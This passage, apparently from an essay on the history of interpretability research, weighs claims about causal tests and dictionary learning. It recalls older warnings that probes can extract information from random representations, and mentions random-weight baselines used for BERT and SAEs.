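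The reply about causal tests is strongest for induction heads in small models and weaker as a general contrast between the communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite causal evidence from 2019 on attention and syntax, and say that many early studies of neurons in NLP confirmed their findings with interventions. They acknowledge that newer work on attention patterns includes causal checks more often. Scale is the clearest advance for dictionary learning, though it is little evidence of who had the idea.

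The omission matters beyond credit because the older literature also included warnings. By 2016, critics had noted that some interesting properties of word vectors were unrelated to how well a model performed. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Clark and colleagues therefore included a BERT with mostly random weights among their baselines, and Heap and colleagues later ran the same kind of control on SAEs. Students who had started with research on probes would have had reason to ask for that control when they first saw a labelled latent.
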